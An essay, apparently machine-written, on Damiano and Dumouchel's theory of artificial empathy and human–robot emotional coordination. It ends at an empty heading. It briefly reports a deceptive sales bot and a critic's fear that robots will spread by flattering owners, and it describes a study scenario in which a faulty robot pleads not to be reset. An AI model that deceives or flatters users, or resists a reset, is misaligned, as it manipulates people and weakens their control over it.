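# Luisa Damiano on artificial empathy, anthropomorphism and human–robot affective co-evolution

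## Damiano's work on social robots and what she means by co-evolution

Luisa Damiano is an Italian philosopher of science and full professor of logic and philosophy of science at IULM University in Milan. She works mainly on the "sciences of the artificial", the fields that study life and mind by building things, such as robotics and synthetic biology. Since about 2007 she has repeatedly asked under what conditions a robot can become a social partner for a person, and whether an emotional exchange with it can be genuine if the robot has no feelings. She developed her answer mostly with the Canadian philosopher Paul Dumouchel, who taught at Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto, and for part of that time with Hagen Lehmann, a researcher trained in psychology and computer science. They hold that people and robots can have real emotional exchanges, though these are narrow and unlike those between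 people. They call the field artificial empathy, which covers both the design of robots that interact with people through emotional signals and the study of what results.

### Social robots and the embodied mind

A social robot is one that its designers want people to treat as a partner in interaction and not only as a tool. In *Artificial Empathy*, a summary of their book for the Social Trends Institute, Damiano and Dumouchel mention therapeutic mediators for children with special needs, assistants that help old people stay independent, and coaches for rehabilitation. Most of these support human staff rather than replace them. The philosopher Craig DeLancey (2018), in *Living with Robots*, a hostile review of the book of the same name, lists the features that Damiano and Dumouchel look for. The robot has no single specific purpose. It is meant to be seen and interacted with, unlike a toaster,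 which people stop noticing. It has some autonomy and enough authority to do its job, as a nursing aid needs people to heed it. In *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel*, an interview with Huby and Ervas (2025), Dumouchel added that the robot must have a body. By "robot" he means a three-dimensional object that moves about and can alter its surroundings, which excludes phone apps and chatbots.

Above all, such a machine needs social presence, meaning its user's sense of being in the company of someone. In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, Damiano and Dumouchel (2018) explain this by contrasting social robots with the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the origin of the word "robot". Čapek's robots are near-perfect biochemical copies of people whose makers treat them as things, whereas social roboticists try to get mechanical things to play the part of someone. A closer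 precedent, which Damiano and Dumouchel discuss in a later paper, is Lester del Rey's story "Helen O'Loy" (1938), in which two friends give a housekeeping robot feelings and social skills and then find themselves treating it as a person.

Designers achieve this effect in different ways. Paro, a robot seal, has a lifelike animal body but very little social intelligence. Jibo does not look like a living thing and appeals to people through its behaviour. Affetto combines human-like looks and behaviour.

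According to Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, two developments turned social robots from fiction into a research subject. In the "embodiment turn" of the 1990s, many cognitive scientists stopped thinking of the mind as a program that could run on any hardware and came to see it as dependent on having a body in an environment. The human environment consists largely of other people, so anyone building an intelligent robot on this view had to think about its social abilities from the start. In the 2000s, human–robot interaction became a research field in its own right. Its researchers wanted people and machines to work together better, which led them to robots that use human social signals. Damiano sees this as a reversal, because the builders of social robots were taking human social life as their model for the machine, after fifty years in which artificial intelligence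 researchers had taken the computer as their model of the human mind.

### From laboratory visits to a theory

Damiano's collaboration with Dumouchel on artificial empathy began with a grant application. As Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas, Damiano was finishing her doctorate around 2007 when she applied to work with him in Kyoto on empathy. Postdoctoral researchers in Japan could also apply for a large government grant, but it had to be for a different topic, so the two coined "artificial empathy" and proposed that, thinking it might appeal to the government. It did, and for nearly two years they visited robotics laboratories almost monthly. Dumouchel noticed that the engineers relied on psychological theories of emotion that he thought mistaken and that did not even fit the robots they were building. Much of Damiano and Dumouchel's later philosophy reads as an attempt to supply a theory that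 fits those robots.

Damiano and Dumouchel kept a public diary of the visits on the Fondazione Bassetti site. In its opening post, *Artificial Empathy* (2008), they asked three questions. Are researchers who try to produce emotional relations between people and machines simulating something (a very good puppet) or creating something (an independent agent)? Are emotions human traits that a machine can only imitate, or do they appear in the interaction itself? And at what point does an imitation become the real thing? The first laboratory report covers ATR, a research company near Kyoto, where Takayuki Kanda explained his work on robots for social use. The diary also covers a workshop on technology and empathy in health care that Damiano and Dumouchel helped to organise in Kyoto in January 2009. Takanori Shibata, the inventor of Paro, spoke there and then invited them to his laboratory (Fondazione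 Bassetti, 2009).

The publications that followed each added something.

- In 2012, at the International Conference on Social Robotics, Damiano, Dumouchel and Lehmann ran a session on artificial empathy. They argued that an empathic robot needs no inner life, only the ability to coordinate with its partners and surroundings as events unfold.
- Damiano, Dumouchel and Lehmann, in *Artificial Empathy*, their proposal for a special issue of the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, put co-evolution on the agenda: they asked how human and robotic emotional systems might change together in a society that contains both. The issue came out in 2015.
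- In their own article for it, Damiano, Dumouchel and Lehmann (2015), in *Towards Human–Robot Affective Co-evolution*, proposed giving up the view of emotions as states of individuals in favour of a relational one.
- *Living with Robots*, by Damiano and Dumouchel, came out in French in 2016 and in English in 2017. It is the book-length version, and in it they argue that engineers who build social robots are also doing a kind of anthropology.
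- The 2018 paper added the defence of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits and feelings to things that are not human.
- In 2020 they replaced the question "Can robots have emotions?" with the question whether robots can coordinate emotionally with people. Damiano and Dumouchel (2023) restated the argument in a book chapter.
- Damiano (2024), in *Epistemologia dell'empatia artificiale*, writing alone and in Italian, called for a move from an ethics of limits to an ethics of possibilities.
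- Most recently Damiano has written an encyclopedia entry on artificial empathy, so far a preprint, which traces where the concept came from and how its meaning has shifted.

Damiano and Dumouchel do not quite agree on that last point. In the entry, Damiano defines artificial empathy as artificial agents' capacity to take part in emotional exchanges that their users interpret as empathic. Dumouchel said in his 2025 interview that he and Damiano use the term for a research process, not a characteristic of the robot. Their joint work uses both senses (Damiano's 2024 essay uses the term for an area of research), and readers have to tell from context which one is meant.

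It is easy to credit Damiano with arguments that Dumouchel wrote in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*. They explain at the end of the paper that they planned it together and that each took responsibility for the final form of certain parts. Damiano wrote the introduction, the first section on social robotics as "applied anthropomorphism" (designing robots to prompt users to treat them as social agents), and the subsection on synthetic ethics, their proposal to study the ethics of robots case by case. Dumouchel wrote the abstract, the second section on anthropomorphism and social coordination, and the subsection in which he argues that a blanket condemnation of social robots leaves ethics powerless.

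So although Damiano put her name to both papers, Dumouchel wrote the 2018 argument that anthropomorphism is a tool for interacting. He also wrote that paper's account of affective coordination, the process in which agents who express emotion to each other shape one another's readiness to act. He had been developing that idea since his book *Émotions* in the 1990s. The 2020 paper doesn't break down who wrote what, but its references give some clues. It cites Dumouchel's earlier work for affective coordination and Damiano's for the criteria it uses to judge robots as scientific models.

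### Understanding by building

Those criteria belong to the synthetic method, also known as "understanding by building". A researcher takes a theory of some natural process, builds a system that works the way the theory describes, and sees whether the process appears. If it doesn't, the theory is missing something. If it does, the researcher can alter the system in ways that nobody could alter the original. Damiano also works on synthetic biology, which provides some of the clearest examples. Biologists build artificial cells partly to find out whether they can use current theories to recreate the processes that formed the first living cells, and partly to explore and manipulate the chemical signalling among bacteria.

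Damiano and Dumouchel judge such a model by two tests that Damiano first proposed with the robotics researcher Lola Cañamero in 2010. A model has phenomenological relevance if it behaves like the natural system, whatever produces the behaviour. It has organizational relevance if it reproduces the mechanism that underlies the behaviour, according to a pertinent scientific theory. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a builder might copy the mechanism correctly and get behaviour that the original never shows. Damiano and Dumouchel also allow for "interactive" relevance, where the artificial system draws a natural one into an exchange that is itself worth studying. Paro and Keepon, another simple social robot, contain nothing like an animal's emotional system, but people still respond to them with feeling, so researchers can use them to study human feeling.

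The result of the organizational test depends, as the authors acknowledge, on the tester's theory of emotion. Someone who thinks that emotions arise from private mechanisms within an individual will look for those mechanisms and find almost none in today's robots. Someone who thinks that emotions arise between agents will look at the exchange and score the same robots higher. Building a robot therefore can't by itself settle which theory is right. DeLancey makes a related objection. The book says that the synthetic method looks for explanations in the joint relationship between an agent and its environment, and he replies that every current account of the mind could accept that. The accounts disagree about which events inside the agent an emotion requires.

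In social robotics, the natural system under study is the user. People who build social robots have to guess what makes users feel that they have company or keeps them talking, and they build those guesses into the robot. Damiano and Dumouchel conclude that bringing such a robot into a social setting is equivalent to a scientific experiment on those guesses, and so an inquiry into human nature. In 2018 Damiano described the resulting discipline as a kind of "synthetic anthropology". It would compare people with robots, much as comparative psychologists have long compared them with other animals, except that the robots' abilities keep changing as researchers rebuild them. Dumouchel's example, in Technologist's *Artificial empathy*, is hitchBOT, a little robot that crossed Canada by hitch-hiking and depended on people's willingness to take it further.

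Damiano argues that there is something to study here because users don't know how to classify social robots. She cites a 2002 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, which found that members of online forums about AIBO, Sony's robot dog, regarded it as neither alive nor not alive. She also cites Sherry Turkle, an ethnographer of technology and a leading critic of social robots, for the phrase "alive enough". The forum members were presumably fonder of AIBO than most people would be, but Damiano says the same ambiguity appears among children, teenagers and the elderly, so the finding probably doesn't rest on enthusiasts alone.

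The word "experiment" is a stretch, though, because experimenters normally make a prediction and compare it with something, and a family or care home that acquires a robot usually does neither. Dumouchel also recalls that the engineers he met adopted their theories of emotion because they felt they had to cite something well established, and that they cared about whether the machine worked. If so, a robot's success is weak evidence for the theory its maker cites, but it may still be evidence for an unwritten assumption built into the machine. Finding such assumptions is roughly what Damiano and Dumouchel set out to do.

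### Co-evolution

Damiano and Dumouchel describe co-evolution as a circular process. Designers test their hypotheses about human sociality by building them into a robot. Living with the robot may also change people, by "revealing, amplifying and reorienting" parts of their social life. Researchers use what they learn from this to design the next robots, which people in turn have to get used to. Damiano and Dumouchel admit that they do not know what the changes will be. They think nobody could know in advance, because the changes are part of the process by which people will come to understand them. They take this idea from the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard, who held that science discovers the world by transforming it.

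Dumouchel's remarks on Paro to Huby and Ervas illustrate how one turn of the circle might go. Shibata once said that he wanted to make a robot with no purpose, the opposite of a coffee maker, so that it could serve any purpose through social contact. Dumouchel thinks Paro went too far, because it "has no world". A dog watches a fly go past or fetches a stick, so its bond with its owner depends partly on things they both attend to, whereas Paro has only its user. Dumouchel calls this a relation of pure sociality and considers it unhealthy; his extreme case is a person so obsessed with an enemy that everything else disappears. He wants designers to give later robots their own objective to pursue alongside a human being. This example includes all three steps, the guess, the discovery and the revised design, but the discovery is one philosopher's observation, and he offers no measurements for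 it.

Damiano and Dumouchel write of an "artificial social species", but this is not evolution in the biological sense. Robots don't breed, and designers, companies and buyers decide which kinds there will be more of. DeLancey's sharpest criticism starts from this point. He gets daily calls from "Stacey", a sales program that pretends to have dropped the phone, and companies go on copying such a program only if it fools people. He expects robots to spread in the same way, by smiling at their owners and praising them. Damiano and Dumouchel offer no guarantee against that. They say the circle is neither necessarily vicious nor necessarily virtuous, and they mean synthetic ethics as a way to influence it while the robots are still being designed.

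In 2008 Damiano and Dumouchel expected emotional machines to change the world perhaps more deeply than the internet or the mobile phone had. By 2020 they described the emotional range of existing robots as quite limited. In 2025 Dumouchel observed that robots like Paro deal with a few people at a time, in particular settings, while a system like ChatGPT answers millions at once. If people and machines are already changing one another across whole societies, it is probably happening mostly with systems that lack the physical bodies of the robots for which Damiano and Dumouchel developed their account.

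## Emotion as coordination between people and robots

Anyone building an emotional robot has to decide whether to give it a mechanism that produces emotions or only a way to display them. Damiano and Dumouchel call these options internal and external robotics. Internal roboticists model the mechanisms that generate emotion in people or animals. External roboticists work only on the face, voice and movements that display it. Both approaches have known weaknesses. Deep models of emotion are extremely hard to build, and people don't find a purely expressive robot credible.

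The split resembles the philosopher John Searle's 1980 distinction between strong AI, the attempt to create a real mind, and weak AI, the attempt only to simulate one. Damiano and Dumouchel think that emotional robotics has moved beyond this choice because of a third approach, the affective loop, in which the user's and the robot's emotional expressions keep prompting each other. Quoting the interaction designer Kristina Höök, they say users should "step-by-step feel more and more involved with the system". The robot therefore has to fit its expressions to the user's, an ability they call "intelligent expression", a term from Paiva, Leite and Ribeiro (2014). The robot may also have a mechanism that generates emotions, but its engineers can invent one unlike anything in an animal. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, an overview by Lim and Yalçin (2026), likewise covers both empathic behaviour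 that researchers have copied from people and animals and behaviour they have devised for machines.

The boundary between the third approach and external robotics isn't sharp. In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, Damiano and Dumouchel allow that a robot with only realistic looks and movement can sustain an affective loop. So the third approach differs mostly in the designer's goal, which is to create an exchange between a person and a robot.

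### A chess game with iCat

Iolanda Leite, Ana Paiva and their colleagues in Lisbon built one of the clearest examples. Their robot, the Philips iCat, played chess with children on an electronic board. It has a mobile face but cannot move the pieces. *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) describes the software in enough detail to follow one cycle of the loop.

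1. The child makes a move. From visual cues and the state of the game, the software estimates how likely it is that the child feels good or bad.
2. It then appraises the situation from the child's side of the board and chooses one of nine facial expressions to match. A fainter "mood" stays on the robot's face for longer.
3. If the child seems unhappy, the robot adds some form of support. It might offer a hint, pay a compliment, say that it still believes in the child, or play a bad move on purpose.
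4. The robot announces its own move and the child plays it on the robot's behalf. The child's reaction to all this becomes the input for the next turn.

The robot also uses information from previous weeks. It greets a returning child by name, mentions who won last time, and bases its choice of support partly on that child's earlier sessions.

Sixteen children aged eight or nine, all of whom had chess lessons at their Portuguese school, played one exercise a week for five weeks. Each session lasted about 20 minutes, and the children filled in questionnaires after the first and last. Leite and colleagues predicted that the ratings would not change, which was ambitious because people tend to lose interest in robots once the novelty fades. In the group's earlier trial, the iCat had shown emotions only about how it was doing in the game. Over five sessions with that version, users' ratings fell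 for attention and for how much they and the robot influenced each other.

This time the ratings stayed roughly level, except that the rating for how much the child's and the robot's behaviour depended on each other went up. The children also rated the robot's support from 0 to 3. Every child gave the top score to "I can count on iCat", and the average for "iCat cares about me" was 2.75. In an older American sample, children rating the second statement for their friends and classmates had averaged 2.27.

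These numbers support only tentative conclusions. The study had no control group, only the comparison with the earlier trial. With sixteen children, overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence that nothing changed. The 416 American children were about 13 on average. The adapted support scale had an internal consistency of 0.52, against 0.91 for the original, so its items may not all measure the same thing. Leite and colleagues also point out that children like to please adults, especially at school.

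*Modelling Empathic Behaviour in a Robotic Game Companion for Children* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2012) gives better evidence that the empathy itself mattered. This single-session study compared versions of the iCat robot with and without empathic behaviour, and children viewed the empathic version more favourably. The researchers warned, though, that badly chosen empathic behaviour can have the opposite effect.

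The 2014 interviews show how one cycle of the loop can fail. Leite and colleagues asked the children to name the weirdest thing the iCat had done, and six named a moment in the game. "He let me capture his Queen, and I didn't understand why!" one said. The robot had a routine for losing pieces on purpose to cheer up a struggling child, but the children took its bad moves for blunders, so those moves weren't working as support.

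### The inheritance from Descartes

A natural reaction to the iCat is to think that it only acts as if it cared. In the 2018 paper, Damiano and Dumouchel trace this reaction to René Descartes, who held that mind and body were different substances and that an immaterial soul did the thinking. Cognitive scientists later replaced the soul with a computation that could run on any suitable hardware, which is why many people find it fairly easy to grant that a machine might really think.

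Descartes held that the body produces emotion and the mind experiences it directly, so an emotion is always genuine for the person who has it. Its public expression comes afterwards, and the person can suppress or fake it. The expression is true only if it matches the inner state. A robot has no inner state to match, so on this view any emotion it expresses must be false. Damiano and Dumouchel see the same view behind Sherry Turkle's claim that a simulated feeling is never a feeling.

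According to the 2018 paper, the 2015 article had already identified two Cartesian assumptions that builders of affective-loop robots depart from. The first is that an emotion is private to a self-contained individual, and the second is that an expression reports an emotion that already exists. The iCat's smile, for example, is meant to affect the child. In the abstract of the 2015 article, Damiano and colleagues argue that a relational view of emotion "can create genuinely new emotional and empathic processes" between people and robots, which is a stronger claim than saying that it better describes existing ones.

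The history may well explain why so many people share the intuition, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A person can reject dualism completely and still think that an emotion requires something to happen inside whoever has it. Several roboticists hold that view.

Damiano and Dumouchel trace their alternative to Thomas Hobbes. They also cite mirror neurons as a mechanism that may support it. These brain cells fire both when a person expresses an emotion and when that person sees someone else express it. At most, mirror neurons would help to explain the human side of an exchange with a robot.

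### Expression before emotion

The theory starts from a question that Damiano and Dumouchel think game theorists skip: "who do you want to play with?" A standard model of coordination takes as given that two agents have partly overlapping interests, and the theorist works out how they can act together. But how much a person wants a joint project often depends on how much he or she likes the other people in it, and their enthusiasm depends in turn on how they are treated. Damiano and Dumouchel think that affective coordination settles these attitudes, which has to happen before there is anything to cooperate or compete about.

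Coordination begins with expression. People in each other's company are always expressing something through posture, gesture and tone of voice, mostly without noticing, and each person's expression partly determines the other's attitude. Dumouchel gave Huby and Ervas the example of liking someone. Whether I like her depends, especially at first, on whether she likes me, and vice versa. We can't settle this by reasoning, since neither of us can decide first. The back-and-forth between us settles it in practice, though I may end up liking someone who doesn't like me. The process can't be deliberate either, because if I needed an intention towards her in order to form one, I could never start.

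Damiano and Dumouchel use "emotions" to mean the moments that stand out in this continuous process. A moment may stand out because the two people have reached a stable point, because their attitudes have suddenly reversed, or because one of them still cannot tell what the other intends. On this account, an emotion is an effect of people expressing themselves to each other, although people normally suppose that the emotion causes the expression.

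To explain how an emotion can still belong to one person, they compare it to being taller than someone. That John is taller than Louise is a fact about John, but he couldn't be taller than anyone if nobody else existed. Similarly, they argue, sadness is a property of the sad person, but that person couldn't have it independently of others. The other people need not have caused the sadness or be what it is about.

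The comparison shows that a property can belong to an individual and still depend on other people, but not that sadness is such a property. An opponent can say that sadness is more like John's height, which he would keep on a desert island.

If no inner state lies behind an expression, there must be another way to tell whether it is sincere or faked. Damiano and Dumouchel propose that "sincerity is consistency", meaning roughly that an expression is sincere if it reliably indicates how the relationship will continue. By this standard, a robot that encourages a child and then keeps helping is sincere. But a patient con artist would also seem sincere until he took the money, so the standard often works only in hindsight.

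On this view, emotion depends on both the person and the robot, so the question "Can robots have emotions?" is badly posed because it treats emotion as belonging to the robot alone. Damiano and Dumouchel ask instead whether robots can coordinate affectively with people. Researchers can study this by experiment, and the answer may differ between robots and situations.

The new question does not commit them to the view that robots feel. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas flatly that robots don't have emotions, but that engineers can program how a robot reacts to emotional cues. That denial may not be consistent with the 2020 definition. If a moment counts as an emotion because of its place in an exchange, and never because of anyone's mental or bodily state, then a robot that takes full part in the exchange seems to have the emotion as much as its user does. Presumably he meant "emotions" in the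 everyday sense.

Their theory also needs different evidence from what the iCat studies provide. Damiano and Dumouchel complain that roboticists who rate a robot by its users' impressions treat its sociability as something users perceive, when they should look for it in the interaction. Two statements on the 2014 questionnaire, "iCat was influenced by my mood" and "I was influenced by iCat's mood", together come close to defining affective coordination, but the answers record only what the child believed. The software logged every move and the children's estimated feelings. Leite and colleagues could have used these logs to check whether the robot's expressions changed how the children played, but they based their conclusions on the questionnaires and interviews.

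### The puppet objection

Critics reply that a robot, like a puppet, has no emotional states and so cannot return anyone's feelings. They accept that people may become attached to it, as they do to dolls, but argue that the relation remains one-sided however well its designers shape the interaction.

Damiano and Dumouchel concede much of this. They agree that robots are objects and that their builders borrow from puppetry, and they themselves call social robots "sophisticated dolls". Their claim is about the doll's role in the exchange, and they defend it with the two tests for models from Damiano's work on the synthetic method: phenomenological relevance (the model behaves like the original) and organizational relevance (it works by the same mechanism).

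The critic is right to call today's robots imitations if emotions come from private mechanisms. But if emotions come from coordination, the mechanism to reproduce is the exchange between agents, which no single agent contains, so it matters much less that the robot has no emotional mechanisms inside it. A robot and a person can reproduce parts of this exchange together, and Damiano and Dumouchel say many current robots partly pass both tests.

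They say that, given that result, one could treat the robots either as incomplete models of human or animal partners or as partners of a new kind. They choose the second reading and warn against seeing coordination with robots as merely "less of the same".

This reply won't persuade a critic who rejects the coordination theory, since he would apply the tests to the robot's internal workings. But the tests do show that it is coherent to say a robot can be more than a fake without being a copy of a person.

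The objection also has a more literal version. A good puppeteer can make a puppet respond beautifully to a child, but the child is really coordinating with the puppeteer. Damiano and Dumouchel give KASPAR, which therapists use with autistic children, as an example of a robot with a wide range of affective coordination. KASPAR is semi-autonomous, and Dumouchel explained to Huby and Ervas that such robots take their instructions from a computer or a person. When a person is at the controls, at least some of the coordination is with that person. The iCat is a better example for the theory because it ran by itself once someone had typed in the child's name.

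### Roboticists who look inside

Domenico Parisi, who worked on artificial life and robotics at Italy's National Research Council, agreed that the mind depends on the body. But in *The other half of the embodied mind* (2011), he argued that robots that make emotional faces, or recognise ours, don't really have emotions. Roboticists had copied the outside of the body and how it interacts with its surroundings. In his view, emotion comes from the brain's interaction with the inside of the body, so a robot would need internal organs and systems of its own to have emotions.

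He also thought that emotions help an animal switch quickly to the right motive, since it has many and can't pursue them all at once. He and his colleagues tested this on simulated wheeled robots that had to find food and escape from an occasional predator. Simple neural networks controlled the robots, and the researchers bred the more successful robots over generations. In one population the networks had an extra "emotional circuit", a few units that responded to the predator and could stay active afterwards. These robots stopped searching for food and fled at once when the predator appeared, and they lived longer than robots without the circuit. The circuit also helped when robots had to choose between eating and either drinking, mating, caring for offspring or resting an injury.

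Parisi said that such robots really "feel" their emotions, but he meant only that the emotions have a definite function in controlling behaviour. Feeling in this sense doesn't require experience, so anyone who thinks the iCat lacks feelings because it lacks experience should think the same of Parisi's robots.

Lola Cañamero, the robotics researcher with whom Damiano first proposed the two tests, is less categorical. In *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research* (2019), she takes seriously the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs's demand that an emotional robot be "constituted internally in respects that are relevantly similar to humans". She specifies those respects using functions of emotion listed by the psychologist Nico Frijda: signalling that an event matters to the system's concerns, detecting difficulties in dealing with it, and resetting priorities accordingly. A machine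 that performs some of these functions can be said, in part, to have emotions from a functional point of view, whatever it is made of.

Her own early simulated agents had an artificial physiology, with variables they had to keep in balance and "hormones" that altered their behaviour. Too much anger could make an agent bump into things and harm itself. The iCat has nothing comparable at stake, since neither a lost game nor an unhappy child damages it. I think this difference is the internal camp's most serious objection to the affective loop, and Damiano and Dumouchel don't really answer it.

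Cañamero also warns against circularity. A theorist who defines emotion as X, Y and Z, and then applies the word only to whatever has X, Y and Z, has discovered nothing. This is a problem for anyone who requires internal organs by definition, but also for Damiano and Dumouchel, who define emotion as a moment of coordination and then find that robots that coordinate qualify. They accept that their definition clashes with ordinary usage, and compare everyday ideas about emotion to everyday ideas about physics, which physicists rightly ignore. But physicists are justified in ignoring those ideas because their own theories predict better, and the 2018 and 2020 papers contain no prediction that a theory of emotion as internal would get wrong.

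### Solitary fear, soft toys and robots that do not change

Emotions that people feel alone are the hardest case for the theory. A climber who slips on an empty mountain is terrified but has nobody to coordinate with. Parisi's robots are in much the same position, since each lives by itself and its predator is only an object. Damiano and Dumouchel say that another person need not be the cause or target of an emotion, but they still require a process involving at least two agents. They don't work through an example of an emotion felt alone.

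They could say that solitary emotions derive from past or imagined exchanges, which is plausible for shame or grief but much less so for the fear of falling. Or they could deny that the climber's terror is an emotion in their sense, as their attitude to ordinary usage permits. That would be a serious drawback, because fear is the emotion whose mechanisms neuroscientists have studied most closely. In one passage of the 2020 paper, they make the narrower claim that emotions which emerge in social relations are collective creations. On that reading, the climber is not a counterexample, and the theory still covers the emotions that a social roboticist needs it to explain.

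Damiano and Dumouchel class soft toys with comfort food as "emotional regulators", things that change how a person feels without taking part in an exchange. The iCat must differ because it would have responded differently to a different child, whereas a teddy bear offers the same face whatever the child does. By this test the iCat takes part in an exchange, but Paro, the robot seal, is a borderline case. Dumouchel himself told Huby and Ervas that Paro is almost "a glorified teddy bear". Responsiveness alone is also too weak a test, since a doll that giggles when a child squeezes it is responsive too.

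The definition of affective coordination requires more than that, because each party has to change what the other is disposed to do. Damiano and Dumouchel acknowledge that exchanges with robots change the users' dispositions to act and only "sometimes" the robots' own, adding in a footnote that this depends on the type of machine. If only the user changes, the robot's influence does not yet count as coordination by their definition, and the puppet objection still applies to robots of that kind. The iCat comes closer to meeting the definition because its choice of support depends on its history with the child, though it chooses from a small set of prepared responses.

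An experimenter could test how much mutual adjustment, which is central to the theory, matters by giving half the children a robot that replays the expressions it had made to somebody else. If those children felt just as well supported as the others, mutual adjustment would matter little. The closest evidence suggests that it does matter. In a 2010 study that Leite and colleagues describe, Cramer and colleagues showed people a four-minute video of an actor playing a game with an iCat, and viewers trusted the robot less when its empathic reactions didn't fit the situation. However, the viewers did not interact with the robot themselves.

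## Why Damiano and Dumouchel do not treat anthropomorphism as a mistake

A social robot works only if its users attribute some feeling or intention to it, and psychologists long regarded such attributions as errors. On the traditional view, anthropomorphism is a bias that leads people to put things in the wrong category, as when someone thinks the sea is angry. Scientists were supposed to train themselves out of it. Writers in this tradition expected to find it mostly in young children and in what they called "primitive people". If they are right, a designer who gives a robot a face is exploiting a human weakness.

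In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, Damiano and Dumouchel respond to the traditional view that anthropomorphism is a mistake with three claims that are easy to confuse. They say that anthropomorphism evolved because it was useful, that designers can use it to make people comfortable with robots, and that it is a basic mechanism of interaction that doesn't rest on false beliefs. Only the third claim contradicts the traditional view, because a mistaken tendency could also have evolved because it was useful, and designers could still use it.

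### The evolutionary argument

Damiano takes the evolutionary claim from anthropologists and cognitive scientists of religion. They argue that early humans who readily saw faces and bodies in ambiguous shapes were quicker to spot predators, tell friends from enemies and form alliances with other tribes. Some attribute this readiness to a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that errs on the side of seeing agents. Damiano adds that psychologists increasingly treat anthropomorphism as a permanent part of the human mind rather than a stage that children outgrow.

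But a detector can be useful even if it is often wrong. A person who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses a few seconds, while the opposite error may be fatal. So the evolutionary story explains why people would make this mistake, without showing that it isn't one. Bruni and colleagues (2018) accept that position in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*. According to *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Anthropomorphism*, the editorial of the collection in which both papers appeared, they think anthropomorphism is a logical mistake that still helps scientists, for example in studying animals.

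A habit that helped early humans may also cause problems now. In *When a feature becomes a bug*, Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026) asked 519 people to imagine a malfunctioning home robot. The manufacturer tells the owner to reset it, which will erase its memories, and the robot pleads with the owner not to. Taking a plea seriously is usually sensible among people, but here it could leave the owner with a faulty machine.

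### Appearance, movement and the uncanny valley

Designers need to know what triggers the tendency to anthropomorphise, and Damiano describes two triggers, human-like appearance and realistic autonomous movement or behaviour. The basic hypothesis is that a robot with enough of either can cross a "social threshold", at which people experience it as another social agent and are willing to deal with it as one.

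Damiano places existing robots within a triangle with Paro, Jibo and Affetto at its corners. Paro relies on its looks, Jibo on its behaviour, and Affetto on both. She thinks robots anywhere in the triangle tend to reach the threshold.

Designers can rely more safely on a robot's movement than on its human appearance. The roboticist Masahiro Mori conjectured in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the resemblance is nearly perfect and liking suddenly collapses into the "uncanny valley". Damiano and Dumouchel explain this collapse as a mismatch between appearance and movement. People may recoil from a robot that looks very human but moves badly, whereas an object that looks nothing like a person but coordinates its movements with someone's tends to seem likeable and sociable. They conclude that realistic behaviour matters more than human likeness.

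A plausible reason is that a human face creates expectations about behaviour, whereas good behaviour creates few expectations about looks. Such expectations might also explain why users accept Paro even though it moves so little like a real animal, since few of them have handled a seal and know how one should move.

The evidence that movement matters more is less clear than the theory suggests. Fink, Mubin and colleagues (2012), in *Anthropomorphic Language in Online Forums about Roomba, AIBO and the iPad*, found that people used significantly more anthropomorphic language about the robot dog AIBO than about the Roomba vacuum cleaner or the iPad. A Roomba also moves by itself, so autonomous movement is evidently not enough. But AIBO both looks and behaves more like an animal than a Roomba does, so the comparison can't separate the effects of appearance and behaviour.

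A human-like face can clash with more than a robot's movement. In *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions*, Fujii, Wu and Minato (2026) had 14 adults chat with Nikola, an android with 29 actuators for its face. Afterwards the participants reviewed the recordings and rated, among other things, how strange each expression was in the context of the conversation. After expressions they rated as strange, they had looked less at the robot's mouth and moved their own mouths more. Apparently, an android can seem odd even when its expression is well formed, because the expression doesn't suit the moment. The study was small and exploratory, but it suggests that the mismatch account should cover what an expression means as well as how smoothly the face moves.

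### What AIBO's owners wrote

To show that robots do cross the threshold, Damiano cites Kahn, Friedman and Hagman, who analysed people's unprompted posts about the robot dog AIBO in online forums. A later version of the study, by Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), covers 6,438 postings. In the 2002 version, 79% expressed conceptions of AIBO's "essences", 60% of its agency and 59% of its social standing. The University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids best friend* (2002) describes these findings more concretely. Most people said that AIBO had physical properties such as a brain, that states of mind lay behind its actions, and that it kept them company. One wrote of caring about AIBO "as a pal".

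However, the participants rarely wrote that AIBO deserved respect, had rights or was responsible for what it did. Damiano gives this finding little attention, though it may be the most useful one for her case. Someone who sincerely believed that AIBO had feelings would presumably think it wrong to hurt it. If owners talked about its moods but rarely drew that conclusion, perhaps the talk was mostly a way of interacting with the robot. Forum posts can't settle this, because nobody asked the owners what they literally believed.

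The AIBO researchers were less positive about the result. In *Social and moral relationships with robotic others*, they accepted that people often respond to robots socially, and do so quickly and powerfully, but called the relationship "psychologically impoverished", especially from a moral perspective. They also worried that people, particularly children, might come to accept robot pets without the responsibilities that a live animal brings.

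### Ascribing and inferring

Some roboticists defend their use of anthropomorphism by distinguishing a good kind from a bad kind. The bad kind is ascribing human traits to an object, such as a doll, that does nothing to suggest them. In the good kind, a person infers the traits from the object's behaviour. They argue that this inference is based on evidence and may even be a plausible explanation of what a robot does.

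Damiano and Dumouchel call this distinction "mildly self-serving". It lets social roboticists share the traditional scorn for anthropomorphism while exempting their own products, and it flatters the engineers who work to make a robot behave well.

The distinction has two further weaknesses. First, an inference from behaviour can be false, and is more likely to be false when somebody has designed the behaviour to invite it. If a robot's maker programs it to look sad when its user leaves, the sad look is poor evidence of sadness. Second, the distinction sorts familiar cases badly. A driver who accuses her car of breaking down on purpose is responding to something the car did, so by this standard her anthropomorphism would be the respectable kind.

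*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) draws a related but more useful distinction between humanlikeness, which designers build into a machine, and anthropomorphism, which is what observers infer about it, whether or not the designers intended it. The 2018 paper blurs the two by using "applied anthropomorphism" to describe engineers modelling a robot's abilities on human ones. An engineer who gives a robot the ability to take turns in conversation hasn't attributed anything to it, because the robot does take turns. The dispute is about what users then attribute to the robot, such as affection.

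### The temperamental jigsaw

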